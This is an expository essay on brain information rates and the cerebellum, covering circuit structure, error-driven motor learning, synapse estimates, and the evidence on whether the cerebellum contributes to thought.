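Comparing the information that enters the brain with the information that behaviour expresses is another way to ask how much of the brain serves the senses. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that about 10⁹ bits per second enter the brain and that behaviour expresses about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

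For the output, they ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignore differences that don't matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is

**2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second**

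How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. In case fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister also look at tasks in which people first take in information and only later act on it. If there are N equally likely arrangements to take in, the information is log₂N bits:

| Task | Information | Time taken | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |
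| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | about 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | about 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |

These are record or near-record performances. The other activities they list range from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses in a laboratory to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rates vary partly because the methods differ. For example, listening to English is put at 13 bits per second, while a study of speech in 17 languages gives 39.

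The input figure comes from the eye, which has about 6 million cones, the light-sensitive cells used in colour vision. Each can transmit about 270 bits per second, which gives a total of 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this signal before it reaches the brain. The optic nerve has a million axons, so with each firing 50 spikes per second at 2 bits per spike, it carries at most 10⁸ bits per second. The ratio between what enters the brain from one eye and what behaviour expresses is therefore closer to ten million than to the hundred million that Zheng and Meister emphasise.

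Zheng and Meister use the gap to distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits needed to control behaviour. They attribute the outer brain's large number of neurons to the need to analyse every patch of a visual scene at once. They describe primary visual cortex as 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, or a billion in total, reasonably close to the 0.6 billion estimated above. Thought, by contrast, seems to proceed one step at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Zheng and Meister consider it unexplained why the inner brain needs so many neurons for this. According to Scientific American, they suspect that the need to switch between tasks and combine information from different circuits is part of the reason.

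They also point out that a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. This assumes that the neuron fires a few spikes per second. At 0.16 spikes per second, the average Carlsmith takes from Lennie's energy budget, it would transmit about 0.3 bits per second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure of 10 bits per second would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. As an illustration, Paradromics, a company that makes brain-computer interfaces, describes posture with 14 joint groups, each with 10 possible positions and updated 10 times a second. This takes 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. That overstates the information, because a knee's current position is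 an excellent predictor of its position a tenth of a second later. Still, Sauerbrei's objection seems right, and it suggests that a good deal of the brain's output serves bodily control that the typing test doesn't measure.

Another objection is that people take in far more than they can report, such as the detail of a whole visual scene. Zheng and Meister reply that much of this richness is an illusion. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point of gaze, and people remember little of what lies elsewhere. They also consider unconscious learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop altered visual circuits, but narrowing the full range of orientations to 40 degrees conveys only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This example shows that one kind of unconscious learning needs little information, but not that all kinds do.

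The rate's main limitation for comparing brains with machines is that it measures results and gives little information about the work behind them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the rate at which a person forms task-relevant distinctions and turns them into outcomes. A chess player who thinks for a minute and picks one of 32 equally likely moves expresses 5 bits, or less than 0.1 bits per second, however many positions she examined. Similarly, a program that searches for the factors of a large number prints few digits after a great deal of arithmetic. So a rate of 10 bits per second doesn't imply that reasoning needs only a few neurons or a slow computer.

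### Is the division fixed?

The shares above describe what regions usually do in healthy, sighted adults. If sensory cortex can take over other work, "5 billion neurons for vision" is a better guide to how a typical brain uses those neurons than to what they could do.

Brain scans of people born blind show activity in the occipital cortex, which mainly processes vision in sighted people, when they read Braille or listen to speech. Briefly disrupting this area with magnetic pulses can cause errors in reading Braille and finding words, which suggests that it contributes to these tasks. Neuroscientists disagree about how much this reflects a new function and how much an ability that sight normally masks. Either way, the findings don't show that the area does the same work for language in sighted people.

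Visual areas become active when sighted people picture an object with their eyes closed. Someone who solves a geometry problem by imagining a figure may therefore be reasoning partly with cortex classed as visual in the estimate. But people who report having no mental images can also solve such problems, so imagery is probably one of several methods.

The layout of the cortex can shift after early brain damage. Gordon and colleagues describe a person who had strokes on both sides of the brain around the time of birth. The strokes destroyed the top third of primary motor cortex, yet the person has typical motor ability. The hand zone is smaller and lower than usual, with planning regions above and below it. The case is good evidence that borders within motor cortex are flexible, but because motor functions stayed within motor cortex, it is only weak evidence that any region can do any job.

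In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one hemisphere, usually in a child with severe epilepsy. Many patients can talk and reason afterwards, and some have IQ scores in the normal range, though many score well below it, often because of the disease that led to the operation. Patients typically lose half of their field of view and fine control of the opposite hand permanently, so vision and hand control seem to depend more on particular tissue than reasoning does. One hemisphere, which has about 8 billion cortical neurons in a typical brain, can therefore sometimes support ordinary reasoning if it takes over early enough. An adult who loses the same tissue to a stroke usually recovers much less.

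## How the cerebellum controls movement

People with a damaged cerebellum can still move, but less accurately. They overshoot or stop short when reaching for a cup, an error neurologists call dysmetria, and they walk unsteadily. The commands to the muscles evidently start elsewhere, and the cerebellum corrects them.

Neuroscientists know the cerebellum's wiring unusually well because its cortex repeats the same small circuit almost everywhere. *Cerebellar Motor Learning* takes this uniformity as a sign that the cerebellum applies a single algorithm to many tasks, and that a region's task depends on its connections.

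### The circuit

A signal takes the following path:

1. Mossy fibres bring it in from the brainstem and spinal cord. These axons carry information from the senses and copies of motor commands. Each supplies about 500 granule cells, according to *Modulation, Plasticity and Pathophysiology of the Parallel Fiber-Purkinje Cell Synapse*.
2. A granule cell combines the signals from a handful of mossy fibres. It typically has about four short dendrites, with one mossy-fibre input on each.
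3. The granule cell's axon rises towards the surface of the cerebellum and splits in two. The branches, called parallel fibres, run in opposite directions for several millimetres.
4. The parallel fibres pass through the dendrites of Purkinje cells, which spread out in flat fans at right angles to them. A parallel fibre makes contact with about half of the Purkinje cells it passes, usually at a single synapse on each.
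5. The Purkinje cells send axons to the deep nuclei, clusters of neurons beneath the cerebellum's cortex, and to a few targets in the brainstem. These axons are the cortex's only output, and they inhibit the neurons they reach.

The deep nuclei also receive direct excitation from branches of the incoming fibres, so they become more active when Purkinje cells fire less. They pass this change on to the brainstem and thalamus. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* estimates that 800 to 900 Purkinje cells converge on each nuclear neuron.

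Purkinje cells receive a second kind of input from climbing fibres, which come from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, and wind around the Purkinje cells' dendrites. In adult mice, most Purkinje cells have only one climbing fibre. A spike in the climbing fibre triggers a large, distinctive response in the Purkinje cell, called a complex spike. Complex spikes occur only about once a second, while the cell fires dozens of ordinary spikes in the same time. The climbing fibre therefore has little direct effect on the cell's average output, but it could signal an error.

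### Learning from errors

The leading theory of the cerebellum is named after David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito. As *Learning from the past* summarises it, mossy and parallel fibres carry the information needed to shape a movement, and climbing fibres signal errors in it. An error signal changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses that were active at the time. Marr expected these synapses to strengthen, but Albus expected them to weaken, and Ito's experiments supported Albus.

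In its simplest form, the theory treats a Purkinje cell's output as a weighted sum:

**output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ**

Here x₁ is the activity of the first parallel fibre, w₁ is the strength of its synapse, and so on for all n fibres. After an error, each weight changes according to

**change in wᵢ = −β × error × xᵢ**

where β is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If a fibre was silent, xᵢ is zero and its weight stays the same, so the error alters only those synapses that could have contributed to it. Each synapse needs just two pieces of information, its own activity and the error, and both are available where the synapse is.

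This is close to the rule engineers use to train simple artificial networks. The main difference is that a network's designer can calculate the error exactly, whereas the cerebellum has to get it from the senses.

### Keeping the eyes steady

The best-studied test case is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes opposite to the head so that the image on the retina stays still. Its basic pathway is a chain of only three neurons. The first carries signals from the balance organs of the inner ear to the vestibular nuclei in the brainstem, and the second relays them to the third, which makes the eye muscles contract.

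The reflex doesn't wait for visual feedback, which makes it fast but unable to correct itself during a movement. If the eye muscles weaken with age, or someone puts on glasses that magnify the scene, the same command no longer produces the right eye movement, and the image slides across the retina. Climbing fibres signal this slip to the flocculus, a small part of the cerebellum whose Purkinje cells inhibit neurons in the vestibular nuclei.

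Suppose the head turns right at 10 degrees per second. The brainstem pathway alone would turn the eyes left at 11 degrees per second, but inhibition from the Purkinje cells takes off 3, so the eyes move at 8 and the image slips at 2. Two parallel fibres are active during the turn, each with an activity of 1 and a weight of 1.5. With β set to 0.25, each weight falls by 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. On the next turn the inhibition is 2 instead of 3, and the slip is half what it was:

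| Turn | Weight of each active fibre | Inhibition | Eye speed | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 9.75 | 0.25 |

If the eyes moved too fast, the error would be negative and the weights would rise. The real system is more complicated. *Error detection and representation in the olivo-cerebellar system* counts 14 component reflexes, which connect ten balance organs to the six muscles of each eye.

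Recordings support much of this account. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* reports that climbing fibres in the flocculus respond strongly when the reflex is too weak or too strong, and that training changes the Purkinje cells' firing in the direction expected if synapses had weakened. However, the paper also reports that artificially activating climbing fibres taught animals to strengthen the reflex but not to weaken it, even though natural errors of both kinds activate these fibres. An error signal therefore doesn't always cause learning, and something else must determine whether it changes the synapses.

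Researchers also long disputed where the change occurs. Early experiments in monkeys pointed to the vestibular nuclei instead of the cerebellum. According to *Translational Approach to Behavioral Learning*, researchers now accept that learning takes place in both. *Synaptic Plasticity in Medial Vestibular Nucleus Neurons* discusses a possible reason for having two sites. The slip signal reaches the flocculus about 100 milliseconds late, which is too late to match errors to the right inputs when the head shakes quickly. The reflex can be trained only at frequencies below about 10 shakes a second, yet it is accurate at up to 25. If the cerebellum learns from slow movements and its output then gradually adjusts the brainstem pathway, the reflex can improve for fast movements too.

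### Learning to blink

Eyeblink conditioning tests the theory on a learned response. An experimenter plays a tone to a rabbit and, a fraction of a second later, blows a puff of air at its eye, which makes it blink. After many repetitions, the rabbit blinks in response to the tone, and its eyelid is most fully closed at about the time the puff is due.

According to the Marr–Albus–Ito theory, mossy fibres carry signals about the tone and climbing fibres carry signals about the air puff. The parallel-fibre synapses that are active just before the puff weaken, so after training the Purkinje cells pause their firing just before the puff is due. This releases the deep nuclei from inhibition, and they trigger the blink.

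Richard Thompson's laboratory tested these predictions in rabbits in the 1980s and early 1990s. Destroying a small area of the deep nuclei abolished the learned blink but not the reflex blink to the puff, so the rabbits had lost the memory but could still blink. Electrically stimulating the mossy fibres could replace the tone, and stimulating the inferior olive could replace the puff. When the researchers temporarily silenced the deep nuclei during training, the rabbits had to learn from the beginning once the nuclei recovered. Silencing the next station on the way to the eyelid also prevented blinking during training, but those rabbits blinked at the tone as soon as the station recovered. The learning therefore seems to take place in the cerebellum rather than in the pathway from it to the muscles. Germund Hesslow's group later recorded Purkinje cells in ferrets and found the pause that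 the theory predicts.

These experiments are better evidence for the circuit than for the particular learning rule. In 2011, Martijn Schonewille and colleagues reported that mice engineered so that their parallel-fibre synapses did not weaken still learned to blink at a signal and to adjust the eye reflex. *A cerebellar learning model that reproduces the behavior of vestibulo-ocular reflex adaptation* (Clopath, Badura and colleagues, 2013) likewise cites growing evidence that other synapses play a significant role. The timing is also hard to explain. A weighted sum can produce a well-timed pause only if different parallel fibres are active at different moments after the tone. Hesslow's group found that Purkinje cells could learn the timing even when researchers stimulated the same parallel fibres throughout, which suggests that some of the timing happens inside the cell.

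The model also simplifies by treating each Purkinje cell as computing a single sum. In *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, Busch and Hansel (2025) found that human Purkinje cells almost always have several main branches, and that some receive more than one climbing fibre. In mice, about a quarter of the cells with several branches receive multiple climbing fibres that carry distinct signals. If the branches learn separately, one human Purkinje cell may function as several units in the model. Researchers have not yet been able to test this in living people.

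### Predicting the result of a movement

The eye reflex needs the right command for a given head movement. For other movements, it would help to know what a command is about to do. A forward model makes this prediction:

**predicted state of the body = f(current state, copy of the motor command)**

The prediction is useful because the senses are slow. If visual feedback takes 100 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre per second has travelled 10 centimetres by the time the brain sees where it was. Someone who steered by feedback alone would correct errors that no longer existed and tend to overshoot. With a forward model, the brain can correct the movement using an estimate of where the hand is now. It can also subtract the expected sensations from the actual ones, which makes it easier to notice a touch or push it did not cause.

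The cerebellum has the right inputs for predicting sensations, because its mossy fibres carry both sensory signals and copies of commands. The same learning rule could also work if the climbing fibres signalled the difference between predicted and actual sensation, since error-driven changes in the weights would then gradually improve the prediction. *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control* applies this general approach to eye movements, with the cerebellum learning a model of the eye and its surroundings.

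There is less direct evidence for this than for the eye reflex. In *Disrupting State Estimation in the Human Cerebellum*, Chris Miall and colleagues (2007) asked people to move an arm sideways and then reach for a target. A magnetic pulse over the cerebellum just before the reach made them miss. Their errors were consistent with planning the reach from where the hand had been about 140 milliseconds earlier, as though they had lost the prediction and had only delayed feedback. This fits a forward model in the cerebellum, but it could also fit one elsewhere that depends on signals from the cerebellum.

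Some electric fish provide clearer evidence that this type of circuit can learn predictions. A structure in their hindbrain that closely resembles the cerebellum learns to cancel the sensation caused by the fish's own electric pulses. When an experimenter changes that sensation, the circuit learns to cancel the new one.

### Why there are so many granule cells

A Purkinje cell could form a weighted sum if it received input directly from mossy fibres, so it isn't obvious what tens of billions of granule cells add. The usual explanation is based on a limitation of weighted sums.

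Suppose the cerebellum should make a correction when mossy fibre A or mossy fibre B is active, but not when both are. If A alone gives a sum large enough to trigger the correction, and B alone does too, then A and B together give an even larger sum. No choice of weights solves the problem. Now add a granule cell that fires only when A and B are both active. With weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the new cell, the sums are 1, 1 and 0, and the correction occurs only when it should. (Parallel fibres excite Purkinje cells, so a negative weight has to act through the inhibitory neurons between them.)

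Each granule cell combines signals from a few of the many mossy fibres. Across many granule cells, similar input patterns become easier to tell apart, so a simple learning rule can handle them. Theorists call this expansion. It works best if the granule cells respond differently from one another, because thousands of cells that all respond the same way are no more useful than one.

### Why about four inputs work well

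Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal degrees of synaptic connectivity*, asked how many inputs each cell should have for the expansion to be most useful. They measured the variety of the cells' activity by its dimension:

**dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)**

Each λ measures how much activity varies along one independent pattern. If three patterns contribute equally, the dimension is 3² ÷ 3 = 3. If one pattern accounts for nearly all the variation, the dimension is close to 1, however many cells there are. A higher dimension generally lets a Purkinje cell learn more distinct associations.

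If each granule cell had only one input, it would just copy a mossy fibre. A few inputs per cell allow vastly more combinations. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* modelled a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, containing about 180 mossy-fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. There are about 42 million ways to choose 4 terminals out of 180, so every granule cell can easily have a different combination. As the number of inputs rises further, the cells share more of them. Two granule cells each connected at random to 4 of the 180 terminals would share 0.1 on average. If each were connected to 100, they would share more than 50, and their activity would be much more alike. Extra inputs also take up space and wiring that could be used for more cells.

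Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that, in a circuit with the cerebellum's proportions, the dimension peaks when each cell has about as many inputs as real granule cells do. The same theory gives roughly the right number for the corresponding cells in fruit flies, which is a useful check because the theory wasn't fitted to a single animal. Billings, Piasini and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using a different approach in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* (2014). In their models, having few inputs per cell was best for representing signals without losing information while keeping only a small fraction of cells active.

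The result assumes that granule cells don't learn which inputs to use. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues let an error signal train the input synapses, cells with many inputs worked better than cells with few. This could explain why Purkinje cells, whose synapses the climbing fibres train, have around a hundred thousand times as many inputs as granule cells do.

The best coding scheme may also depend on the task. Most theories assume that the cerebellum sorts random patterns into categories. In limb control, however, similar positions usually need similar commands. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that a larger share of granule cells should be active for tasks like this than the older theories suggested.

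Even tens of billions of granule cells are too few for every possible combination of inputs to have its own cell. *Processing of Multi-dimensional Sensorimotor Information in the Spinal and Cerebellar Neuronal Circuitry* points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input had 10 levels, 10 inputs would need 10 billion cells and 12 would need a trillion, about ten times as many as the human cerebellum has. The cerebellum must therefore generalise from situations it has met to new ones, or receive inputs that other circuits have already simplified.

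### How many synapses the cerebellum has

The circuit also makes it possible to estimate the cerebellum's share of the brain's synapses. Two kinds of synapse matter most:

**cerebellar synapses ≈ granule cells × inputs per cell + Purkinje cells × parallel-fibre contacts per cell**

The first term is fairly small, at about 0.3 trillion for 69 billion granule cells with four inputs each. The higher stereological count of 109 billion cells, with five inputs each, would raise it only to 0.5 trillion.

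The second term is larger and much less certain. *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum* lists adult counts of 11.2 to 15.3 million Purkinje cells in half a cerebellum, which implies 22 to 31 million in the whole. Researchers estimate the number of parallel-fibre contacts on each cell by multiplying the length of its dendrites by the number of spines per micrometre. Spines are the small bumps on the dendrites where these synapses form.

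Estimates of spine density and dendrite length in human Purkinje cells vary a great deal between studies. Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024), in *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, found about 2 spines per micrometre and an average of roughly 20 millimetres of dendrite per cell, or about 40,000 spines. Busch and Hansel found 6.8 spines per micrometre and 64 millimetres of dendrite, or about 430,000 spines. They give a range of 400,000 to 600,000 spines, and also suggest that a cell may receive up to a million inputs.

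Masoli, Rizza and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* (2025) and estimated that a human Purkinje cell has about 360,000 spines. They consider the often-quoted figure of a million too high. Their estimate is the most sensible one to use, though it is based on few cells. Busch and Hansel, for example, reconstructed the full dendrites of only five human Purkinje cells. Incomplete staining could explain the low counts, because it makes thin branches and small spines easy to miss.

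The comparison uses two estimates for the cortex. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites a figure of about 100 trillion spines. The second estimate multiplies the volume of the cortex's grey matter by the density used in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Azevedo and colleagues' figures imply that the cortex has about 630 grams of grey matter, or roughly 610,000 cubic millimetres, which would contain 400 trillion synapses. The table compares the cerebellum with both figures, and the last two columns show the cerebellum's share of the synapses in the cerebellum and cortex combined.

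| Estimate | Purkinje cells × contacts | Granule cells × inputs | Cerebellar total | Share if cortex has 400 trillion | Share if cortex has 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 million × 40,000 | 69 billion × 3 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3% | 1% |
| Middle | 28 million × 360,000 | 69 billion × 4 | 10 trillion | 2.5% | 9% |
| High | 31 million × 1 million | 109 billion × 5 | 32 trillion | 7% | 24% |

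The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but, by every estimate, a far smaller share of its synapses. The middle estimate is 2.5% to 9%, and the full range is 0.3% to 24%. The 24% figure requires both the lower figure for the cortex and a spine count that the 2025 review rejects.

The formula leaves out some synapses, but probably too few to change this. Parallel fibres also contact inhibitory neurons such as stellate cells. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* gives about 1,000 of these contacts per stellate cell, so even ten stellate cells per Purkinje cell would add only 10,000 contacts to the 360,000. Climbing fibres add at most a few thousand synapses per Purkinje cell in rodents.

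Many of the synapses in the second term may also have little effect. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* cites evidence that 80% to 85% of parallel-fibre synapses are "silent", meaning that a spike produces almost no response. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues interpret this differently, based on recent work in mice: only about 7% of spines have no incoming fibre, 15% have two heads and respond strongly, and the remaining 78% respond weakly or slowly. Either way, counting every synapse equally would overstate how much the parallel fibres affect the cerebellum's output at any one time. Silent synapses may still be useful for learning, because a weight that has fallen to nearly zero records that an input should be ignored.

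## Whether the cerebellum contributes to thought

Shiller's estimate of what a mind needs leaves out the cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. That is reasonable only if the cerebellum's signals either don't depend on the content of a problem or don't affect the answer. Anatomy and brain scans can show what signals the cerebellum receives. Testing whether the cerebellum affects the answer mostly requires studying people whose cerebellum is damaged or missing.

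### Loops with the prefrontal cortex

No axon runs directly between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. Signals from the cortex first reach the pontine nuclei in the brainstem, and returning signals pass through the deep cerebellar nuclei and the thalamus. Conventional tracers travel along one neuron and stop, so anatomists could not use them to follow the whole route. Early searches for links with the prefrontal cortex found only a few.

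Peter Strick's laboratory got round this with viruses that cross synapses. Kelly and Strick (2003), in *Cerebellar Loops with Motor Cortex and Prefrontal Cortex of a Nonhuman Primate*, used a strain of rabies that moves backwards, from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals, and a herpes virus that moves forwards. They compared the arm area of monkeys' primary motor cortex with area 46, a part of prefrontal cortex.

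The cerebellum folds into ten lobules, numbered I to X, and the largest parts of lobule VII are called Crus I and Crus II. The arm area had loops with lobules V and VI and with a second zone around lobule VIII. Area 46 had a loop with Crus II, which lies between those two regions. In each loop, the part of the cerebellum that received signals from a cortical area also sent signals back to it. In *An Unfolded Map of the Cerebellar Dentate Nucleus*, Dum and Strick (2003) mapped the next stage of the return route, a deep nucleus called the dentate, and found that the zones projecting to different cortical areas hardly overlap.

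This is good evidence that the monkey cerebellum can influence prefrontal cortex, but it doesn't show what the influence is for. Prefrontal cortex also helps plan movements, so a loop between the two might not serve abstract thought.

### The cerebellum at rest

Researchers can't inject viruses into people's brains, so they look for matching activity in scans of people at rest, as they do to map networks in the cortex. Buckner, Krienen and colleagues (2011), in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, scanned 1,000 adults aged 18 to 35. They assigned each point in the cerebellum to the cortical network whose activity best matched its own. They made one map from 500 people and checked it against a second map from the other 500, and the two were very similar.

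Most of the cerebellum matched association networks. Almost half matched two of them: the control network, which is active in demanding tasks, and the default network, which is active when people rest or remember. This half included all of Crus I and II. Primary visual cortex and early auditory cortex had no detectable counterpart in the cerebellum.

In their 2019 review *Universal Transform or Multiple Functionality*, Diedrichsen, King and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the cerebellum belongs to core motor networks. If neurons are spread evenly through the cerebellum, the rest contains 48 to 55 billion of them, more than five times the 9 billion in association cortex.

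The method has some weaknesses. Prefrontal and parietal areas in the same network are active together, so a patch of cerebellum connected only to the parietal area would seem to match the prefrontal one too. The correlations are modest, no more than about 0.3 between the pairs of regions that Buckner and colleagues plotted. The method also assigns each point in the cerebellum to a single network, even if another fits almost as well. However, the correlations seem to depend on physical connections. A stroke on one side of the pons, which interrupts the route from cortex to cerebellum, disrupts the usual correlation between the cortex and the opposite side of the cerebellum.

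### The cerebellum at work

A resting scan can't show what a region does. In *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*, King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues (2019) scanned 24 people for about five and a half hours each while they did 26 tasks, which covered 47 conditions. The tasks included arithmetic, remembering sequences, judging what someone else believes, and watching films, and participants switched task every 35 seconds. They had practised for about ten hours beforehand so that the scans would not mainly capture learning.

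Most tasks involve some movement, if only pressing a button. King and colleagues therefore counted the button presses and eye movements in each task, estimated how much activity these explained, and removed it from their maps of the individual tasks. They also used the full data, movement included, to divide the cerebellum into ten regions with different patterns of activity across the tasks. To describe what each region responded to, they used the movement counts and ratings of the mental processes in each task:

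| Region | What best described its activity |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Moving the left hand; moving the right hand |
| 3 | Eye movements |
| 4 | Watching someone else's actions |
| 5 and 6 | Dividing attention; keeping information in mind |
| 7 and 8 | Following a story; understanding words |
| 9 | Finding and understanding words |
| 10 | Recalling events from one's own life |

Processes classed as cognitive explained activity in most of the cerebellum. But the tasks included no foot movements, so this probably understates how much of the cerebellum serves movement.

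King and colleagues checked whether the borders of their ten regions predicted activity in tasks they had not used to draw them, since any set of data can be divided into ten regions. If a border is real, two points on the same side should have more similar activity than two points the same distance apart on opposite sides. For the new tasks, the average correlation was 0.13 higher within regions than across borders. The difference was only 0.03 for the lobules, so the visible folds are a poor guide to function. In a separate set of 186 people, the ten regions also predicted activity better than resting-state maps did.

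The map is an average of people whose activity patterns differ a great deal. They shared only 28% of the variation in those patterns, mostly in the broad layout rather than the fine detail. A newer map, *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping*, also places tasks that require updating, switching and inhibition in lobules VI and VII, so the general location of the cognitive regions seems reliable.

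### Why activity may mislead

Scanners detect changes in blood oxygen, not spikes. These changes are a reasonable guide to local processing in the cerebral cortex, but in the cerebellum they mostly reflect its input. Diedrichsen and colleagues describe animal experiments in which activity in the mossy fibres and granule cells raised blood flow substantially, while even large changes in the firing of Purkinje cells, which carry the cerebellar cortex's only output, had no measurable effect. A scan taken during mental arithmetic could therefore look the same whether the cerebellum was helping with the calculation or only receiving a copy of the cerebral cortex's activity.

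The experiment also compared only different tasks. It showed that adding numbers and following a story produce different patterns, but not that the cerebellum's signals differ between two sums with different answers.

Eye movements also complicate the evidence. Earlier studies linked emotion to lobule VI of the vermis, the strip along the cerebellum's midline. King and colleagues found that unpleasant pictures and sad faces barely activated this area, whereas visual search activated it strongly, even after they accounted for the number of eye movements. They suggest that people in the earlier studies may have moved their eyes differently when looking at emotional pictures.

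Silent speech is harder to rule out. In 1989, Steven Petersen and colleagues found that part of Crus I and II on the right was more active when people said a word related to the one they were given than when they repeated it. Both tasks involved speaking aloud, so speaking aloud could not explain the difference. But someone searching for a related word might silently say several, and King and colleagues corrected only for hand and eye movements.

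Inner speech is unlikely to explain the whole map, because the areas for tongue movements are in lobules VI and VIII, outside Crus I and II. Whether inner speech should count as a confound is also debatable. If the cerebellum helps a person solve a problem by talking it through silently, it has contributed to the solution.

### Adults with cerebellar damage

Schmahmann and Sherman (1998), in *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome*, examined 20 patients whose disease was confined to the cerebellum, using neurological examinations, bedside tests, longer psychological tests and brain scans. They described a pattern of problems with executive function (such as planning and switching between tasks), language, spatial thinking and the control of emotion. The changes were most prominent in patients with damage to the posterior lobe, which includes Crus I and II, and to the vermis.

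The location of the damage suggests that poor coordination does not explain the patients' low scores. Cerebellar damage can slur speech and slow the hands, which could lower a patient's score on a timed test even if her reasoning were intact. But King and colleagues note that damage limited to the posterior cerebellum rarely causes lasting coordination problems. If poor coordination were responsible, patients with damage further forward should have had the clearest cognitive changes.

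Still, 20 patients with several kinds of damage are too few to establish how common or severe the syndrome is. *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome* (2019), a meta-analysis of test results from patients with isolated cerebellar damage, reports that, in its authors' experience, the diagnosis had not become established in routine practice. This may be partly because common screening tests miss the problems. Clinicians who developed a short test for the syndrome found that their first group of cerebellar patients scored in the normal range on two widely used dementia tests. At its strictest threshold, the new test identified just under half of the patients and none of the healthy people.

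These deficits are usually mild. Buckner and colleagues describe the effects of cerebellar damage as profound on movement but subtler on cognition, and Diedrichsen and colleagues describe the effects of adult damage on cognitive tests as often rather subtle. An adult who loses part of the cerebellum may speak less fluently but doesn't lose language, whereas a stroke in the language areas of the left cortex can leave a person unable to produce or understand sentences.

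*Small but Mighty*, an editorial arguing that neuroscientists neglect the cerebellum, supports a cognitive role but calls the findings in adults mixed (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024). Fiez and Stoodley suggest that many studies group all cerebellar patients together, so people with damage to motor regions dilute the effect of damage to cognitive ones. Patients may also compensate with the undamaged part of the cerebellum, other brain systems and deliberate strategies. They could then pass an ordinary test but struggle to learn something new or perform at their best.

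Researchers can test the first explanation by grouping patients by the location of their damage, and Schmahmann and Sherman's results give it some support. The second is hard to refute because it makes a normal score compatible with any theory. But Fiez and Stoodley are right that neuroscientists accept similar reasoning about the cortex. People with damage limited to Broca's area, a region of frontal cortex long associated with speech, tend to recover, and few neuroscientists conclude that the area has no role in language.

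The evidence suggests that the cerebellum makes some kinds of thinking faster or more accurate, but that adults can usually reason without much help from it. Fiez and Stoodley similarly call it a "critical supporting actor", and argue that evolution would not maintain a structure that uses so much energy unless it gave a robust advantage. The cerebellum uses about a fifth of the brain's energy, according to Diedrichsen and colleagues' figures. That is a good reason to think it is useful, but better control of movement could be enough to explain why evolution has maintained it.

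### People born without a cerebellum

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. In every well-studied case that Fiez and Stoodley reviewed, the person had signs of both motor and cognitive impairment. Patients walked late and had slurred speech, and the reports also describe delayed language, low intelligence or poor results at school. Popular accounts sometimes present such people as entirely normal, which Fiez and Stoodley call a "neuromyth".

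*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* follows one girl from the age of 5 to 15. At 5 she had poor coordination, a mild intellectual impairment, and deficits in language, memory and executive function, but she coped fairly well with everyday life. By 11 her verbal memory and her awareness of the sounds in words had declined, and she had developed social problems and anxiety. By 15 her everyday functioning and mental health were far worse.

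Not all of this should be attributed to the missing cerebellum. Parts of the girl's cerebral cortex had also formed abnormally, with too many small folds, and she carried two rare variants of a gene linked to cognitive and psychiatric problems. Whatever stops a cerebellum from forming may well affect the rest of the brain too.

People with an underdeveloped cerebellum are easier to find. *Genetic Variant in GRM1 Underlies Congenital Cerebellar Ataxia* describes a man who learned to walk at about four and still had slurred speech and poor coordination in his twenties. His relatives and doctors had noticed no obvious intellectual disability, though he had attended a special boarding school. He scored 27 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a brief screening test for dementia, and difficulty with Russian may have lowered his score. But this is one of the two tests on which cerebellar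 patients can score normally despite measurable deficits, so his score makes severe impairment less likely but is a poor guide to how well he could reason.

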